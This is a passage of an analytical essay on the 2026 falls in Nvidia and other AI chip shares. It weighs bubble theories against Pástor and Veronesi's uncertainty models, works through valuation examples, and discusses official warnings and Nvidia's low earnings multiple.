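Nvidia's shares had fallen 28 per cent from their record by 11 November, and they fell another 28 per cent by 20 November. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reported that Huang had resigned over an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings* (Phillips, 2026) cited a Reuters report on the 20th that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, were examining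 Nvidia's accounting. When the board reinstated Huang, the shares rose 31.5 per cent, their largest one-day percentage gain since May 2003 (Xinhua, *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns*, 2026). That added more than $900 billion to Nvidia's market value, well over the $589 billion it had lost because of DeepSeek.

On 4 December Nvidia confirmed that its quarterly report would be late and that it had found weaknesses in its internal controls. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson told MarketWatch (*Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*, 2026) that the weaknesses did not appear to have caused errors in the accounts, which removed the bigger risk. The delay and the weaknesses are unrelated to how much computing AI needs.

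### What a bubble is

A bubble is a price above the present value of the cash investors expect from an asset, which buyers pay because they expect to sell to someone else for more. The price can be split into two parts, P = V + B, where V is the value from the discounted-cash-flow formula and B is the bubble. Because B pays no cash, it has to grow for anyone to keep holding it. If investors require a return of r and the bubble has a chance q of bursting each year, then in each year that it survives B must grow by

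(1 + r)/(1 − q) − 1

If r is 10 per cent and q is 20 per cent, that is 37.5 per cent a year. A bubble therefore tends to make a company's share price grow faster than its expected cash flows.

A price that was reasonable under uncertainty can look the same on a chart as one that was a mistake. Investors may pay a high price for a share because the company has a fair chance of making enormous profits, then lose most of their money if the profits do not come. They would have paid too much in hindsight, even though the decision was reasonable when they made it.

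Fama would call a price rise a bubble only if it made a later fall predictable, and he found no reliable evidence of that. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), using 40 cases since the 1920s in which the shares of an American industry had at least doubled within two years. In 21 of them, the shares fell by at least 40 per cent within the next two years. The others held up or kept rising, so average returns after a boom were not unusually low. A steep rise made a crash much more likely, but it gave investors no easy way to profit from selling.

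Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio is evidence against a bubble in its own shares. The share price doubled between the sell-off and October 2026, but profits grew faster. Phillips calculated that the shares cost 34 times the previous four quarters' earnings at the October record, compared with a median of 45 since 2014.

### Pástor and Veronesi on new technologies

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance researchers at the University of Chicago, showed in *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2003) that uncertainty about a company's average future profitability raises the value of its shares. Growth compounds, so a company gains more value from growing faster than expected than it loses from growing slower by the same amount.

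The worked example from the valuation section, in which cash flow grows by 30 per cent a year for five years, shows the size of the effect. The table gives the company's value when investors are unsure of the growth rate but still expect 30 per cent on average. The last column shows what happens when news makes the slower outcome 14 percentage points more likely.

| Growth over five years | Value | Fall after the news |
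|---|---|---|
| 30% for certain | 4,495 | |
| 20% or 40%, equally likely | 4,733 | 9.5% |
| 10% or 50%, equally likely | 5,454 | 17% |

Greater uncertainty makes shares both more expensive and more volatile. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), Pástor and Veronesi calculated how uncertain investors must have been to justify the prices of American technology shares in March 2000. That level of uncertainty also roughly predicted the shares' volatility. They concluded that the shares were not necessarily in a bubble, even though their prices later collapsed.

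The best defence of the investors who sold Nvidia on 27 January 2025 is that they may have been very uncertain about its growth. If they had thought growth of 10 and 50 per cent equally likely, raising the chance of slow growth to 64 per cent would have justified a 17 per cent fall. To support that change, DeepSeek's news needed to be 1.8 times as likely under slow growth as under fast growth. For investors who had given a collapse a 10 per cent chance beforehand, the ratio needed to be 6.6. Such wide uncertainty about growth is plausible, since analysts' forecasts at the time ranged from falling revenue in fiscal 2027 to a tripling.

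The theory's weakness is that nobody can observe investors' uncertainty directly, so a defender of high prices can always assume enough uncertainty to justify them. Volatility is an imperfect check because prices in a bubble are volatile too.

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi explained why prices often fall just as a technology succeeds. While few firms use the technology, investors can spread the risk of its failure by holding other shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can no longer do this, so they require a higher return and pay less for shares. Shares in the new technology rise and then fall, which looks like a bubble in hindsight, although nobody could have predicted the fall. They found this pattern in American railway shares before 1861 and in internet shares around 2000.

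AI hardware may be going through the same change. In January 2025 investors could spread most of the risk that labs would need fewer chips. That is harder now that four companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in a year on data centres and other assets, and many other companies supply them or lend to them.

### The big market delusion

Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran described a different problem in *The Big Market Delusion* (2020). When a large new market appears, founders and their investors are overconfident about their own company. Each company's price may look reasonable by itself, but together the prices imply more sales than the market can provide. Cornell and Damodaran's examples included online advertising and cannabis companies.

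Suppose buyers will spend $300 billion a year on a new product, and five companies compete to sell it. Investors in each company expect it to win 35 per cent of the market. Each forecast is plausible on its own, but together they add up to 175 per cent of the market, or $525 billion. When investors realise that most of the companies will fall short, all five share prices can fall, including the eventual winner's.

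Testing this for AI chips would require adding up the sales implied by the share prices of Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and others, and comparing the total with a forecast of the market's size. The total is hard to calculate because Broadcom also sells software and some of Nvidia's customers compete with it. Alphabet, for example, designs its own AI chips, and Insurance Journal reported that the possibility of selling them to other companies had helped its shares.

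The delusion may be more serious among those customers. If several labs each buy computing capacity on the assumption that they will lead the market, Nvidia sells chips to all of them, including the ones that will lose. Suppose four labs each build enough capacity to serve 40 per cent of the market. Together they have 60 per cent more than the market needs. If demand grows by 30 per cent a year, the labs take almost two years to use the extra capacity, and until then they need no new chips except replacements. The overconfidence would appear in Nvidia's profits before it appeared in the share price.

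OpenAI's finances show how this might happen. In January 2026, investors doubted whether it could spend the more than $1 trillion it had committed to infrastructure, Insurance Journal reported. By the end of November, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20 per cent below its fourth-quarter target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

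So far, forecasters have underestimated sales of AI hardware. Nvidia's sales have already passed Damodaran's January 2025 forecast for the whole AI chip market in 2035. But in the late 1990s, fibre sales also exceeded forecasts for several years before orders stopped.

Nvidia is exposed to such a reversal because it depends on a few large customers and earns a gross margin of about 75 per cent. If one of them cuts its orders, Nvidia has no buyer of similar size to replace it. The high margin also gives every large customer a reason to design its own chips.

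### Falls in chip shares during 2026

Chip shares fell sharply several times in 2026 on very different kinds of news, besides the falls around TurboQuant and Kimi K3. If investors were confident about future chip sales, modest news should not move the shares much.

| Date | What investors reacted to | Immediate fall | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Doubts that the AI spending boom could last | Broadcom, Micron and other chip shares | Micron at a record by 25 June |
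| 1–2 July | A move from chip shares to software | Chip index down 11% | Nvidia at a record in October, but Micron still well below its June peak in September |
| 14 September | Calls for slower AI development | Micron 6%, SK Hynix 7% in the morning | Nvidia at a record three weeks later |
| 13 October | A new Chinese memory-chip design | Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung | Memory shares much lower in late November |
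| 4 December | OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's late report | Nvidia 7.8%, AMD 8.0% | |

The June fall followed a long rally. *Chip stocks fall after extended rally* (Capelouto, 2026) quoted a strategist who thought the market was simply due for a rest.

In early July, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 6.3 per cent on a Wednesday and 5.4 per cent on Thursday, after rising more than 80 per cent in the first half of the year. The Dow Jones reached a record that Thursday, helped by a 5 per cent rise in Apple. Constantin (2026), in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*, described investors moving money from companies that build AI infrastructure to those that sell software. Unlike in January 2025, no lab had announced a cheaper method.

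Nvidia recovered from that fall much better than the memory makers did. Its shares opened more than 7 per cent higher on 27 August, after it forecast 70 per cent revenue growth for its next financial year. Analysts had expected 45 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026). Micron was trading at $916 on 14 September, a quarter below its June record.

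The September fall began with an essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Moadel (2026), in *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff*, reported that a fund of memory shares fell 7 per cent that morning, while one tracking the Nasdaq 100 fell 2 per cent. None of the big cloud companies had cut its capital expenditure. Madison Rezaei, an analyst at Bernstein, pointed out that nobody had called for lower spending, but said many investors had begun to ask what would happen if training slowed. In January 2025 investors had sold because they worried that customers would buy fewer chips if labs could improve AI with less computing. In September they had the same worry because labs might improve AI more slowly.

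In October, shares in the three largest makers of high-bandwidth memory fell after the Chinese company CXMT made progress with a new design, according to Hindustan Times' *Why are Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung stocks falling?* (2026). This news concerned supply, and the threat was a new competitor, as it had been for Zhipu and MiniMax after K3.

The fall on 4 December had at least two causes, Nvidia's late quarterly report and the news about OpenAI. The late report was Nvidia's own problem, and it might even have helped a rival such as AMD. Yet AMD lost 8.02 per cent and Broadcom 7.82 per cent, slightly more than Nvidia's 7.81 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Much of Nvidia's fall therefore probably came from the OpenAI news, which affects every company that supplies computing. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI,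 fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Most American shares rose that day, as they had on 27 January 2025, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

Listing only the falls makes the shares look more fragile than they are. Chip shares also gained more than 80 per cent in six months, and Nvidia gained nearly a third in a day. Pástor and Veronesi's theory predicts large moves in both directions when investors know little about long-run growth. Such moves would also be expected if many holders were ready to sell at the first sign of trouble, so we cannot tell from the falls whether the cause was uncertainty or a bubble.

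### Official warnings and Nvidia's current multiple

The Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned about AI share prices before the falls of 2026. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank judged that American shares were close to their most stretched valuations since the dot-com bubble. It cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half financed from outside the companies, mostly by debt. In its January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update*, the IMF named a reassessment of AI's prospects as one of the main risks to the world economy. It estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, could lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points.

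Both institutions were mainly concerned with the damage a fall would do, especially to lenders. That concern is justified even if prices are right, because a correctly priced share can still fall by half. Neither could say when a fall would come.

Nvidia's shares now look cheap by the usual measures. At the 20 November close of $125.53, they cost 15 times the last four quarters' earnings, the lowest multiple since at least 2014, and 8.2 times expected earnings, according to Phillips. At the higher 4 December price, these multiples are about 16.5 and 9. The multiple of expected earnings had already fallen to 13 before Huang resigned (Duprey, 2026, *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap*). In February 2025, when the share price was only slightly lower than it is now, that multiple was about 30. Expected earnings have more than tripled since then.

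The terminal value formula shows how pessimistic that price is. If a company pays out all its profit and the profit changes at a constant rate g, its shares should be worth next year's profit divided by r − g, where r is the return investors require. At 9 times next year's profit, r − g is about 11 per cent. Investors who require a 10 per cent return would have to expect Nvidia's profit to shrink by about 1 per cent a year for ever.

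Investors may be this pessimistic because they distrust the earnings while regulators examine the accounts. They may also require a higher return, since ten-year American government bonds yielded 5.02 per cent on 4 December, up from about 4.5 per cent on the day of the DeepSeek sell-off. In the worked example, raising the discount rate by half a percentage point lowers the value by about 9 per cent, so interest rates can explain only a small part of the fall in the multiple.

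The remaining explanation is that investors think current profits are unusually high and will fall when customers stop building so fast. Xinhua quoted James St. Aubin of Ocean Park Asset Management as saying that Huang's return did not answer investors' questions about the returns on AI infrastructure. If profits do fall, a low price-to-earnings multiple offers little protection. At $139 a share, Nvidia would trade at 33 times its yearly earnings if its profit halved.
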